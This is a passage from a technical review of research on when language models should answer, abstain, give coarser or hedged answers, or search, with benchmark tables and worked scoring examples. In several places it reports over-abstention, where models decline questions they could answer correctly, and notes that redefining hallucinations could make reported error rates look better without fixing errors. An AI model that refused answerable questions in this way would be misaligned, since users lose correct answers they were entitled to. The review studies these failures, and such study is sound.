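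| | Utility, pooled | Utility, by benchmark | Shortfall, pooled | Shortfall, by benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, RLCR | 0.235 | 0.173 | 0.090 | 0.156 |
| Qwen3 4B, RLEC | 0.214 | 0.153 | 0.013 | 0.114 |
| Qwen3 30B, RLCR | 0.236 | 0.146 | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| Qwen3 30B, RLEC | 0.261 | 0.188 | 0.001 | 0.083 |

RLCR had higher utility at 4B, and RLEC had higher utility at 30B. RLEC had the smaller shortfall at both sizes, but at 4B this seems to depend on the researchers' choice to count accuracy as zero when a model gives no answers. RLCR's shortfall was exactly 0.090 on four of the eight benchmarks, which is what a model would score if it met every target up to 0.8 and attempted nothing at 0.9. On one of the four, GSM8K, the model could solve 93% of the problems, but a user who asked for 90% reliability would apparently have received no answers.

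RLEC's lead at 30B comes almost entirely from SimpleQA Verified and a set of AA-Omniscience questions. Both methods scored below zero on these tests, so a model that declined every question would have done better, and RLEC lost less because it abstained more. RLCR was slightly ahead on four of the other six benchmarks. RLEC's advantage is that it can reach more cautious settings than RLCR's coarse scores allow. It doesn't seem better at choosing which questions to decline, since the two methods were nearly equal when He and colleagues plotted error rates against coverage.

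Both methods failed badly on SimpleQA Verified. The 4B model with RLEC fell short of the target by 38 points on average. The average target was only 45%, which implies that only about 8% of its attempted answers were right. The 30B model missed by 37 points. Neither model was trained on questions that tested memory for obscure facts, and neither knew many of the answers. For such questions, the number in the prompt can make a model more cautious, but it is almost no guide to how reliable the remaining answers are.

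He and colleagues trained each version only once and did not compare RLEC with separate models each trained for a different penalty. It is therefore unclear how much accuracy or coverage a developer loses by using one adjustable model instead.

### When abstention depends on the instruction

A model that adjusts its caution to the prompt may also stop abstaining if the prompt changes. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When they tested the model without the instruction, its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

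A likely reason is that the model rarely abstained without the instruction during training, so reinforcement learning had few such abstentions to reward. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this because its training examples include refusals. Cheng and colleagues' basic supervised model was trained on questions with no instruction attached, and it declined new ones in the same format.

Wang and colleagues advise developers to put the instruction in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation. This can reduce over-abstention, because a developer can leave the instruction out of an application where guesses are welcome. But a developer who forgets the instruction, or replaces the system prompt for another reason, may lose all the benefit of the training without noticing.

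An instruction can also produce abstentions that have little to do with the stated threshold. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* reports that merely offering an "Unknown" option led models to decline questions they could often answer. Examples in the prompt may not help much. Terven and colleagues show their model two examples before each question. One is about the capital of France, which the model should answer, and the other is about the number an unnamed person privately chose yesterday, which it should decline. Each correct response is the same whether the threshold is 0.65 or 0.85, so the examples teach the form of an abstention but not where the threshold lies.

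Researchers can test whether a model applies a given threshold by also supplying the confidence. One prompt in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) contains a candidate answer, the probability that it is correct and the threshold, and the model must choose whether to give the answer or abstain. The model only has to compare two numbers, so a wrong choice can't be due to a poor estimate of its own knowledge.

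### Choosing a design and a threshold

A threshold fixed in training suits an organisation that uses a model for one task, with a stable penalty for wrong answers and enough traffic to justify the training. In the MATH comparison, the separately trained models had their largest advantage over a confidence cut-off at the highest penalty. Idk-HIR suits a developer who can't run reinforcement learning and needs only a rough choice between bold and cautious answering.

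Reported confidence works best where software already stands between the model and the user. The model answers every question, so the software can send a doubtful answer to a human reviewer or show it with a warning. It can also apply different users' thresholds to the same response. Developers can grade the answers the software withholds and so count over-abstentions exactly. A target in the prompt needs no such software and allows finer control, but a model that abstains produces no answer, so a user who wants one has to ask again with a lower target.

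Whoever bears the consequences of a mistake and knows how serious they are is best placed to choose the threshold. That is rarely the company that trains the model. A hospital that deploys a chatbot, for example, can estimate the harm from a wrong dose and the time staff need to check an answer, and *Honesty over Accuracy* recommends considering both when setting the penalty. The hospital could set a minimum level of caution and let users ask for more. For a general chatbot, where the stakes vary between questions, users have more reason to choose for themselves, though they still need a sensible default.

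Whoever sets the threshold should first test several settings on questions like the ones they expect, and compare the errors avoided with the correct answers lost. The developer can help by publishing such results for a range of subjects. Without them, a user who asks for 90% reliability cannot tell whether the model comes close to that target on their subject or gets only 8% of its answers right.

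## Experiments with coarser, partial and hedged answers

A model asked twenty times for a person's date of birth may give many different days and months but the same year every time. If the only options are a full date or "I don't know", the full date will probably be wrong, and the abstention will leave out the year, which the model can give reliably. Researchers have therefore tried graded answers, which fall between a full answer and an abstention, such as the year alone or a full date marked as a guess.

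### Scoring and combining coarse answers

Ordinary grading gives no credit for "1961" if the reference answer is August 4, 1961. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) built a test that gives credit for coarser answers. They had a language model add coarser correct answers to 12,452 factual questions. For a question about who wrote *The Adding Machine*, the list runs from "Elmer Rice" to "an American playwright" to "a playwright". A response is accurate if it matches any answer on the list. A separate informativeness score is 1 for the most specific answer and e^(−λ(i−1)) for the i-th answer, where λ sets how quickly the score falls as answers get coarser.

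The same researchers proposed Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG) to produce such answers. It samples several answers, then prompts a model for the most specific answer consistent with all of them, or "I don't know" if they have nothing meaningful in common. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for the birth date of Mark Bils, a professor, it gave March 22, May 19 and August 15, 1958. All three dates are wrong, but the aggregated answer, "1958", is right.

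With ordinary decoding, Google's PaLM 2-M got 50% of the questions wrong. DRAG and a prompt that allowed "I don't know" each cut this to 35–37%. With the prompt, the model abstained on about 20% of the questions and gave coarse correct answers to about 5%. With DRAG, it abstained on about 7% and gave coarse correct answers to about 20%. Specific correct answers fell from about 45% to just under 40% with either method, so the main difference was that DRAG gave coarse correct answers to many questions that the prompted model declined.

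Some of those coarse answers are probably guesses. Yona and colleagues point out that a model could correctly guess "Russia" as a birthplace from a Russian-sounding name. They also found that accuracy with DRAG stayed almost level as subjects became more obscure, while accuracy on exact answers fell steeply. They infer that models know rare subjects in less detail, though lucky guesses could also explain part of the pattern.

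### Training a model to choose its level of detail

DRAG needs many samples for every question. In November 2026, Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained models to choose the level of detail in a single response. Their main questions ask for the dates and places of birth and death of 1,640 prominent people. They built the training targets from each model's own answers:

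1. Sample 20 answers to a question.
2. Convert each answer into a date or place, along with every coarser value it implies. For example, March 14, 1879 implies March 1879, 1879, the 1870s and the nineteenth century.
3. Find the finest value that at least 16 of the 20 answers support, and rewrite the model's answers to state only that value.
4. If at least 16 answers are usable but no value has enough support, set "I don't know" as the target.

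The training data also included a few questions from the earlier multi-level test, which carried 5% of the training weight. For these questions, the target was the most specific correct answer that the model ranked above 20 wrong alternatives, provided it also recognised all the coarser correct answers.

The main targets depend on whether the model's samples agree, not on whether they are correct. On one test question, all 20 samples from Gemma 4 31B said the chemist Harold Urey was born in 1898, when he was in fact born in 1893, and the tuned model answered "1898".

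To score the answers, Ellinger and Groh give a correct date credit for how much it narrows the possibilities. If an answer leaves an interval of W years, the credit is

G = log(1,000/W) / log(1,000/D),

where D is one day expressed in years. A thousand-year interval earns nothing and an exact day earns 1. A wrong answer scores −1 at any level of detail, and an abstention scores 0. A model with probability p of being right therefore earns pG − (1 − p) on average, which is better than abstaining when p is greater than 1/(1 + G).

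| Answer | Credit if correct | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 1.00 | 50% |
| Month | 0.73 | 58% |
| Year | 0.54 | 65% |
| Decade | 0.36 | 74% |
| Century | 0.18 | 85% |

A model should have more confidence in a coarser answer before giving it, because a correct one scores less and a wrong one carries the same penalty. With 95% confidence in the year, a model scores about 0.46 on average by giving it, so it should give the exact day only if its confidence in the day is above 73%. For places, the credit is 1 for a city, 0.80 for a region, 0.51 for a country and 0.18 for a continent.

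A tuned model could raise its score by being vaguer everywhere. To check for this, the researchers cut every answer from the untuned model down to one fixed level of detail, such as the year. They chose the level that scored best on the test set, which makes this baseline hard to beat. The table gives average scores multiplied by 100.

| | Untuned | Best fixed level | DRAG | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
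| LFM2.5 1.2B, dates | −73.5 | 3.4 | −35.8 | 3.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B, dates | −23.8 | 15.0 | −32.6 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, dates | 20.0 | 29.3 | 36.1 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B, dates | −2.6 | 29.9 | 20.0 | 15.5 |
| LFM2.5 1.2B, places | −34.1 | −7.8 | −34.7 | 9.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B, places | −12.0 | −4.0 | 16.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, places | −19.3 | −7.8 | 18.0 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B, places | 19.2 | 19.2 | 19.7 | 16.5 |

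The three smaller models beat the best fixed level on both kinds of question, but only three of the six leads were clearly larger than chance would explain: Ministral's on dates, and LFM's and Qwen's on places. Gemma did worse than the best fixed level on both, clearly so on dates. On places, prompting the untuned Gemma to give a broader answer when unsure scored 33.0, twice its score after fine-tuning.

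Ellinger and Groh also report the untuned and fine-tuned scores without the penalty for errors. The difference between the two versions of a score equals the share of wrong answers, so readers can calculate the share of each of the three outcomes.

| Correct / wrong / no answer (%) | Dates: before | Dates: after | Places: before | Places: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 13.8 / 85.5 / 0.6 | 56.0 / 14.5 / 29.6 | 31.1 / 65.0 / 3.9 | 47.6 / 8.3 / 44.1 |
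| Ministral 3 3B | 38.4 / 61.3 / 0.3 | 69.5 / 10.4 / 20.1 | 44.1 / 55.9 / 0.0 | 31.9 / 6.3 / 61.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61.0 / 39.0 / 0.0 | 70.1 / 19.5 / 10.4 | 40.2 / 59.5 / 0.4 | 65.4 / 17.7 / 16.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.0 / 48.4 / 1.6 | 62.6 / 35.9 / 1.6 | 59.5 / 39.8 / 0.8 | 61.0 / 39.0 / 0.0 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the tuned model gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, which supervised honesty fine-tuning rarely achieves. But many of the correct answers are coarser. If errors carry no penalty, total credit falls slightly for Qwen on dates and falls for all four models on places. Whether the training helped again depends on the penalty for an error. Qwen gains on dates at any penalty above about 0.1, but Ministral gains on places only if the penalty is above about 0.66.

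Ministral's results on places also show that a model trained to give coarse answers can still over-abstain. When the researchers shortened the untuned model's answers to just the country, 63.8% were right. The tuned model attempted only 38.2% of the questions, so on at least a quarter of all questions it declined to answer even though the untuned model's shortened answer was correct.

As in earlier experiments, the abstentions in the training data affected how cautious the model was. In a test on LFM, giving these abstentions no weight instead of full weight raised the share of correct answers about places from 38% to 69% but lowered the overall score.

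### Recovered knowledge and safe generalities

Ellinger and Groh then tested the models on four kinds of question left out of training: who owns something, who someone is married to, which record label represents an artist, and who wrote a book. When asked who wrote *Henriade*, the untuned LFM named Jean Racine, and the tuned version answered that a French author wrote it. The tuned answer is right, since Voltaire wrote it, but a model could have guessed from the title that the author was French.

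To see how much the coarse answers added, the researchers compared them with a generic reply that is always true, such as "an author" or "a record label". Under their rule, a correct answer beats a wrong one, and the more specific of two correct answers wins. The generic reply therefore loses only to a more specific correct answer.

| | Correct: before → after | Correct and more specific than the generic reply: before → after | Generic reply beats the tuned model |
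|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 6.8% → 38.3% | 6.8% → 33.0% | 61.9% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 11.6% → 36.3% | 11.5% → 34.4% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 20.3% → 52.8% | 20.3% → 32.8% | 48.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 25.4% → 36.2% | 25.2% → 31.8% | 63.9% |

The generic reply beat every model's answers more often than it lost to them, both before and after tuning. The middle column is a better measure of recovered information, and it rose for all four models. But Qwen's correct answers rose by 32.5 points and its informative ones by only 12.5, so most of its apparent gain came from replies about as uninformative as "an author". LFM's gain was mostly real by this measure, although some of it could have come from good guesses.

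Gemma failed in a different way. Before tuning, it abstained on 51% of these questions and got 24% wrong. After tuning, it abstained on 3% and got 61% wrong. An automatic judge of specificity preferred the untuned model's response in 1,103 comparisons. In 916 of those, the tuned model had given a wrong answer where the untuned model had abstained.

The training targets may explain this. Gemma's samples usually agreed, whether right or wrong, so only 105 of its 4,414 targets were abstentions, compared with 748 of 3,491 for LFM. Ellinger and Groh suspect that requiring 16 matching answers out of 20 was too lenient for Gemma, but they did not retrain it with another threshold. Their development data support this suspicion, since requiring all 20 answers to match would have raised the score of Gemma's date targets from 26.4 to 35.7 and only reduced the share of questions with a target from 91%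 to 86%.

All four tuned models gave coarser answers more often when the untuned model had been less confident, both on these questions and on two other test sets. Based on the automatic judge's grades, the odds of a coarser answer were 1.3 to 11.3 times as high at low confidence as at high confidence. The result depends on one training run per model, and a low-confidence answer is not necessarily wrong.

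### Blurring doubtful claims in longer answers

A biography may contain dozens of claims, and a model's confidence can vary from one to the next. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) describes a method called selective abstraction, which edits each claim separately. The model writes a response, splits it into short claims and rates its confidence in each. For every claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of vaguer versions and rates those too. It keeps the most specific version that meets the threshold, or drops the claim if none does, and then rewrites the whole response.

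To measure how much information this removes, the researchers estimate how far each claim narrows the set of possible entities. If N is the number of entities of the relevant type and n is the number that fit the claim, the claim's information is 1 − log n / log N. Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, so replacing the city with the country keeps about 70% of the information.

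Goren and colleagues compared blurring doubtful claims with deleting them, testing five models on 183 biographies and 76 prompts about other subjects across the range of thresholds. For the same amount of retained information, the average error rate with blurring was about 21% lower on biographies and 13% lower on the other prompts, but the remaining errors can still be numerous. The next table gives results for two open models from OpenAI. A claim is unsupported if a fact-checking agent found no support for it in Wikipedia.

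| Confidence threshold | gpt-oss-120b: unsupported claims | gpt-oss-120b: information kept | gpt-oss-20b: unsupported claims | gpt-oss-20b: information kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9% | 100% | 91.8% | 100% |
| 20 | 76.0% | 92.3% | 80.0% | 62.7% |
| 50 | 70.9% | 83.6% | 75.0% | 46.6% |
| 80 | 64.2% | 75.8% | 63.9% | 35.9% |

At the strictest threshold, the larger model's answers lost a quarter of their information and the smaller model's lost almost two thirds, yet most of the remaining claims still had no support. The measure also counts information in false claims, so part of the lost information was false. High thresholds can also leave little worth reading. In one demonstration, a detailed forecast of social media in 2035 shrank to a sentence about people who "interact with software systems created by technology".

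More accurate models may gain less from blurring. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of responses, AI judges found the blurred version more useful in 58 cases and the original in 21. For GPT-5.2, however, they preferred the original in 12 of 20 cases and the blurred version in only 3, even though GPT-5.2 had shown the largest improvement over deletion on biographies, 36%. In many of the cases where the blurred version lost, both versions were about equally correct and the original had more detail. Twenty pairs is a small sample, but the result suggests that a better tradeoff between errors and information doesn't guarantee a more useful answer.

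### Removing doubtful claims or flagging them

In *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) broke human-written responses into claims, estimated the model's uncertainty about each, and treated the most uncertain quarter as unfamiliar. Their first method, UNIT-cut, removes the unfamiliar claims from the training data, much as Becker and colleagues later did with Recall Rewrite.

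In one set of experiments, models were trained on LFRQA, a collection of long answers in seven fields, and tested on biographies. With UNIT-cut, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's claims that were true rose from 50.2% to 70.5%. Its informativeness score, the percentage of comparisons it won against a reference model with ties counted as half, fell from 15.6 to 10.0. GPT-4o judged these comparisons and was told to ignore accuracy. Qwen2.5 14B gained less, from 49.6% to 54.4% true, and its informativeness fell from 47.5 to 39.7. On a broader set of subjects, though, Qwen's accuracy and informativeness both rose. UNIT-cut improved accuracy in all 16 combinations of model and training data, on both test sets, but its effect on informativeness varied.

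The second method, UNIT-ref, keeps the full response and trains the model to list its doubtful claims at the end. The response loses no information, so the method's value depends on whether the flagged claims are the false ones. Wu and colleagues measured this by averaging the share of false claims that the model flagged and the share of true claims that it left alone. Flagging at random scores 50%, and the tuned models scored between 49% and 55%. For example, a model that flagged 30% of its false claims and 20% of its true ones would score 55%.

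The models had learned what the training taught, matching the underlying uncertainty measure with 57% to 72% accuracy by the same calculation. The measure itself was the bigger limit, since it separated true claims from false ones with only 57% to 66% accuracy even with the best possible cut-off. Readers can learn something about the model's uncertainty from flags like these, but very little about which claims to distrust.

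### Faithful uncertainty

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust*, the 2026 paper by Yona and colleagues that simulated the loss from strict abstention, proposes hedging to avoid that loss. In this approach, called faithful uncertainty, the model still answers but chooses words that match its own confidence. "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" should mean that it might well give a conflicting one.

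A faithful model would hedge answers that fall below a threshold instead of withholding them, so the user would still receive the correct ones. Yona and colleagues argue that faithfulness is easier to achieve than perfect accuracy, because a model's consistency depends only on the model and researchers can check it by repeating the question.

However, a hedge does not correct a wrong answer. The researchers redefine a hallucination as a confident error, so a wrong answer with a suitable hedge no longer counts as one. A developer could therefore report fewer hallucinations even if the model gave the same wrong answers. A model that is consistently wrong, as Gemma was about Urey, would also remain confident. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can fix them.

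Hedging can also be less precise than a coarser answer. Ellinger and Groh note that "probably March 10, 1879" leaves unclear whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt. They suggest combining the two approaches, using the level of detail to show what the model can support and the hedge to show its confidence in the rest.

Attaching the same hedge to every answer might be accurate on average, but it wouldn't help a reader decide which answers to check. For this reason, Yona and colleagues require each hedge to match the model's confidence in that answer. Even faithful hedges can be just as unhelpful if the model is about equally confident in its right and wrong answers. The proposal doesn't require the model to tell right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but a reader who wants to find the errors still depends on its ability to do so.

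Others object that users prefer decisive answers, which may be partly why training on human preferences produces decisive models. Yona and colleagues reply that their proposal does not cover creative work, and that in a long answer a model can hedge a single date or line of code. Such narrow hedges are less intrusive, but that doesn't show that people asking factual questions would welcome them.

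Current models are also poor at hedging. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence in their explanations averaged 94%, regardless of the explanations' quality. The paper also describes a fine-tuning method that improved the match between hedges and confidence. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that phrases such as "I think" do not reliably track a model's certainty, and that people may infer a different level of confidence from them than the model has. Training on fixed examples of hedging is difficult, as it is with fixed refusals, because the right hedge changes as the model learns.

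### How people respond to hedges

A correct answer given with a hedge helps only if people still use it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measured how often people accepted an AI partner's turns in a shared task. When the researchers hedged exactly the wrong turns, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the correct, unhedged turns barely changed.

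In a second test, the system hedged according to its own uncertainty, and 69% of the turns it hedged were wrong. Acceptance of these wrong turns fell from 57% to 41%. Acceptance of correct turns that the system hedged by mistake fell much further, from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of wrong turns without a hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. None of these differences was statistically significant, so their sizes are uncertain.

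If these figures are roughly right, 69 of every 100 hedged turns would be wrong and 31 correct. The hedges would lead people to reject about 11 more of the wrong turns and about 12 more of the correct ones. Hedging a correct answer can therefore lose it much as abstaining does, though the user can still see the answer and check it.

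## Experiments with retrieval and tools in place of abstention

A model that gives coarser or hedged answers still relies on what it learned in training. With a search engine or another tool, it can look up the answer when its confidence is low, and abstain only if that fails. This can recover correct answers that abstention would lose, but searches add delay and expense, and poor results can lead the model to a wrong answer.

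### Answer, search or abstain

The answering rule can also cover search if each search deducts points. Suppose, as before, that a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3, and that each search deducts 0.1. A model has a 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly from memory. A search finds a useful document 80% of the time, and when it does, the model answers correctly 95% of the time.

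| Policy for 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Search cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Search, and abstain if that fails | 76 | 4 | 20 | 10 | 54 |

Abstaining on everything loses 70 correct answers. Searching first loses only about 14, all of them among the 20 questions where the search fails.

More generally, let *s* be the chance that a search succeeds, *r* the chance of a right answer after a successful search, *L* the penalty for an error and *c* the cost of the search. Searching is then worth

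s[r − (1 − r)L] + (1 − s)m − c,

where *m* is the value of the better fallback, either abstaining (0) or answering from memory. In the example, the model should search unless it is more than about 92% sure of its answer. Abstaining without a search makes sense only if a search costs more than 0.64 points.

The formula assumes that the model detects when a search has failed. Suppose the questions are obscure and the model's guesses are right only 10% of the time. If it guesses after every failed search, the average score drops from 0.54 to 0.02 points per question, so searching adds almost nothing.

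*Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) tests a similar three-way choice, in which a system can predict, abstain, or pass the question on for a penalty. On a language-inference dataset, the system had lower losses with all three options than with only two.

### What unhelpful documents do

Many systems search automatically and place the results in the prompt. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, first released in September 2025, tests what happens when those results are useless. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each question with no documents in the prompt and used them to sort the questions into known and unknown. They then added ten passages, either all unhelpful or with at least one that contained the answer. A model should decline only when it doesn't know the answer and the passages don't contain it.

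Without documents, Qwen2.5 7B declined none of the known questions and got 78% of them right. With ten unhelpful passages, it declined 35.5% and got only 14.5% right. The table, calculated from the published rates, compares the untuned model with R-Tuning and two kinds of in-context fine-tuning, which add passages to the training prompts. In-context fine-tuning trains the model to give the correct answer if it knows it or the passages are helpful, and to refuse otherwise.

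| Qwen2.5 7B | Known: correct | Known: wrong | Known: declined | Unknown: declined | All questions: correct with one helpful passage in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 14.5% | 50.0% | 35.5% | 37% | 86% |
| R-Tuning | 13.8% | 18.4% | 67.8% | 76% | 79% |
| In-context, unhelpful passages | 57.2% | 15.8% | 27.0% | 58% | 64% |
| In-context, helpful passages | 65.8% | 34.2% | 0.0% | 0% | 83% |

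*(The first four columns of figures are for ten unhelpful passages.)*

R-Tuning nearly doubled the share of known questions that the model declined, but it hardly changed the share the model answered correctly. Most of the extra refusals replaced wrong answers. The model could have answered many of these questions from memory, but the unhelpful passages in its prompt would probably have led it to answer them wrongly. Making the model ignore the passages is a better remedy, and both kinds of in-context fine-tuning largely did this.

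Neither kind of passage is a complete solution. Training with helpful passages eliminated over-abstention, but only because the model stopped abstaining altogether. Training with unhelpful ones kept a reasonable balance when the search failed. But when one passage did contain the answer, the model got 22 percentage points fewer questions right than the untuned model, because it had learned to decline unfamiliar questions even when given the answer.

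### Training search agents to abstain

A search agent writes its own queries, reads the results and may search again before answering. Developers usually reward these agents only for correct answers during training, which discourages abstention. In *BAPO*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared a Qwen2.5 7B model with a version trained this way. On 80 questions, accuracy rose from 41% to 51%, while the abstention rate fell from 19% to 4%.

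Their own method, BAPO, adds a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know" when none of the sampled responses to a question is correct, much as KARL does. It mostly withholds this reward early in training, so that the model learns to search before it learns to abstain. The agent can make at most three searches per question.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents AWA-RL, a method that bases the reward for abstaining on the model's past success rate on each question, *p*. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and an abstention earns 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. Answering has the higher expected reward when *p* is above 0.5 if γ = 1, and when *p* is above about 0.25 if γ = 0.2. During training, the method also lowers the reward for abstaining if the model abstains more than expected, and raises it if the model abstains less.

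The table gives averages for Qwen2.5 7B. BAPO's are over four sets of questions that require several facts, and AWA-RL's are over three.

| | Coverage | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAPO's baseline, reward for correct answers only | 100% | 51.7% | 48.4% |
| BAPO | 86% | 50.5% | 35.9% |
| AWA-RL's baseline, no reward for abstaining | 98.8% | 55.2% | 43.6% |
| Fixed reward of 0.2 for abstaining | 76.1% | 48.8% | 27.3% |
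| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 80.8% | 52.9% | 27.9% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 61.7% | 45.8% | 15.9% |

Both methods avoided many errors while losing few correct answers. BAPO reduced correct answers by 1.1 points and errors by about 12, while AWA-RL at γ = 0.2 reduced correct answers by 2.3 points and errors by about 16. At nearly the same error rate, AWA-RL's rate of correct answers was 4 points higher than the fixed reward's, so it did more than make the model cautious. This advantage was smaller at stricter settings.

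Liu and colleagues also tested the sibling model, trained only for correct answers, on the questions that BAPO declined. The sibling failed 76.7% of them even with five attempts. The remaining 23.3%, roughly 3% of all questions, were probably over-abstentions.

Search agents can also learn to abstain on almost every question. In the AWA-RL experiments, a model that had no initial supervised training and received a fixed reward of just 0.05 for abstaining declined 99.9% of questions. In the BAPO experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model with a fixed reward of 0.5 for abstaining declined 53.1% of questions and got 30.6% right, compared with 44.8% right under BAPO.

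### Searching for what the model already knows

The rewards in BAPO and AWA-RL account for abstaining but not for searching. Other researchers have worked on the opposite problem, agents that look up facts they could have recalled.

*AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Search-R1, an agent trained with a reward for correct answers. It searched on every question, although it could have answered 27.6% of them from memory. The paper's own method trains a model to answer both with and without search, then to judge whether its memory is good enough, using its success rate without search as the label. Compared with Search-R1, the method cut searches by 34–38% and lowered accuracy from 38.1% to 36.0% for a small Qwen model and from 40.7% to 39.0% for a small Llama model.

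A simple penalty for each search worked less well. When each search reduced the reward for a correct answer by 0.05, the Qwen model's accuracy fell to 33.2%, because it often skipped searches that it needed.

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *SAAS* that the need for search also changes during training. The share of questions their model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300, so a list of "known" questions made at the start soon goes out of date. SAAS therefore keeps testing the model with search switched off. If at least two attempts without search succeed, it penalises every search on that question. If none succeeds but some attempts with search do, it penalises only searches beyond the smallest number that led to a correct answer. These penalties begin only after the model has learned to use the search engine, and they apply only to correct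 answers.

| Qwen2.5 7B, average of seven question sets | Accuracy | Searches per question | Known questions on which it searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 29.1% | 0 | 0% |
| Search-R1 | 42.9% | 1.25 | 82.8% |
| HiPRAG | 49.8% | 2.19 | 100% |
| SAAS | 48.7% | 0.97 | 45.9% |

HiPRAG, an earlier method that also tries to limit needless searches, is slightly more accurate than SAAS but makes more than twice as many searches. Per 100 questions, SAAS gives 1.1 fewer correct answers and makes 122 fewer searches. SAAS is therefore the better choice if avoiding about 110 searches is worth more than one correct answer. However, it still searched on nearly half of the questions it could have answered from memory.

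None of these methods for reducing searches rewards abstention, and the abstention rewards above don't include a penalty for searching. Training a model to weigh all three penalties in the worked example would require both an abstention reward and a search penalty.

### Does a model with tools still need to know its limits?

Yona and colleagues argue that a model with tools still needs to assess its own knowledge accurately. Tools solve what they call the storage problem, because the model no longer has to hold every fact. But tools also create a control problem, because the model must determine when its memory is good enough and how far to trust a result that conflicts with it. They warn that benchmarks miss this problem by grading only the final answer. A good search engine can make a model look reliable even if the model can't assess its own knowledge, and the weakness appears only when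 the search fails.

The experiments give mixed support for letting a model decide when to search. Search-R1, which searched on nearly every question, was more accurate than the models trained with AdaSearch to choose. One reason is that those models were poor at recognizing when they could answer from memory. When the Qwen model chose not to search, its answers were right only about 45% of the time. If a search engine works well and costs little, a developer can get good accuracy by always searching, and a model's self-knowledge mainly saves money and time.

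The evidence is stronger on how far to trust retrieved results. In the tests with unhelpful passages, always using the passages turned most of Qwen's correct answers into errors or refusals. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* also reports a remedy that measures the model's uncertainty with and without the passages, then uses both values to decide whether the model should answer from memory, answer from the passages or abstain. With this method, the untuned model declined 28.2% of the questions it knew, compared with 77.0% under a single confidence cut-off. For the model trained with helpful passages, the share fell from 24.3% to 10.6%. However, all the passages in this test were unhelpful, so ignoring them was always right.

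A model can also judge its evidence correctly but fail to act on it. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to eight actions to answer a question and replaced their search results with paragraphs about other subjects. When asked, the models rated these results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Most kept searching until they ran out of actions.

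Better instructions did not reliably solve this. Telling Qwen3 8B that it could answer from memory made it stop searching too early, even when the search engine was about to recover. When the smaller models were told their action limit, they kept going until the last action, and doubling the limit roughly doubled their calls with no gain in accuracy. Showing the models a running count of their own "useless" verdicts did not make them stop either.

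A rule in the surrounding software did help: once the model had judged five search results in a row useless, it could only give a final answer. Averaged over six patterns of search failure and recovery, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 50.1% to 59.8%. The results support Yona and colleagues' claim that control matters, but these agents did not gain control just by recognising useless results, and the developer had to add a rule that acted on that judgement.

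### When abstention is still needed

After a failed search, the model must either answer from memory or abstain. When the software made Claude Haiku 4.5 answer after five useless results, it got 114 of 284 questions right and 170 wrong. Without this rule, the agent had answered only one of these questions by that point, so stopping the search recovered many correct answers. But if a wrong answer does more than about 0.67 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, abstaining on all 284 questions would have been better than answering them all. The experiment gave no credit for abstaining, so it does not show whether the model could have identified the 114 questions it would get right.

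Search can also make models less likely to abstain when a question has no correct answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath et al., 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable because their answers are unknown, they rest on a false premise or they leave out necessary information. Access to search raised accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered correct abstentions on the unanswerable half from 54.7% to 47.7%.

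The effect depended heavily on what the search returned. Six of the models abstained 89–99% of the time when every relevant document indicated that a question had no answer, but only 16–20% of the time when every relevant document seemed to support an answer. Xie and colleagues found that documents of the first kind made up only 13–22% of those retrieved for unanswerable questions, since people seldom write about what nobody knows. A model that searches again whenever it lacks evidence may therefore keep going until it finds something misleading.

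Even when the six models could search, adding examples of good abstentions to the prompt lowered their accuracy on answerable questions from 71.4% to 69.6%, while raising their correct abstentions from 50.2% to 63.4%.

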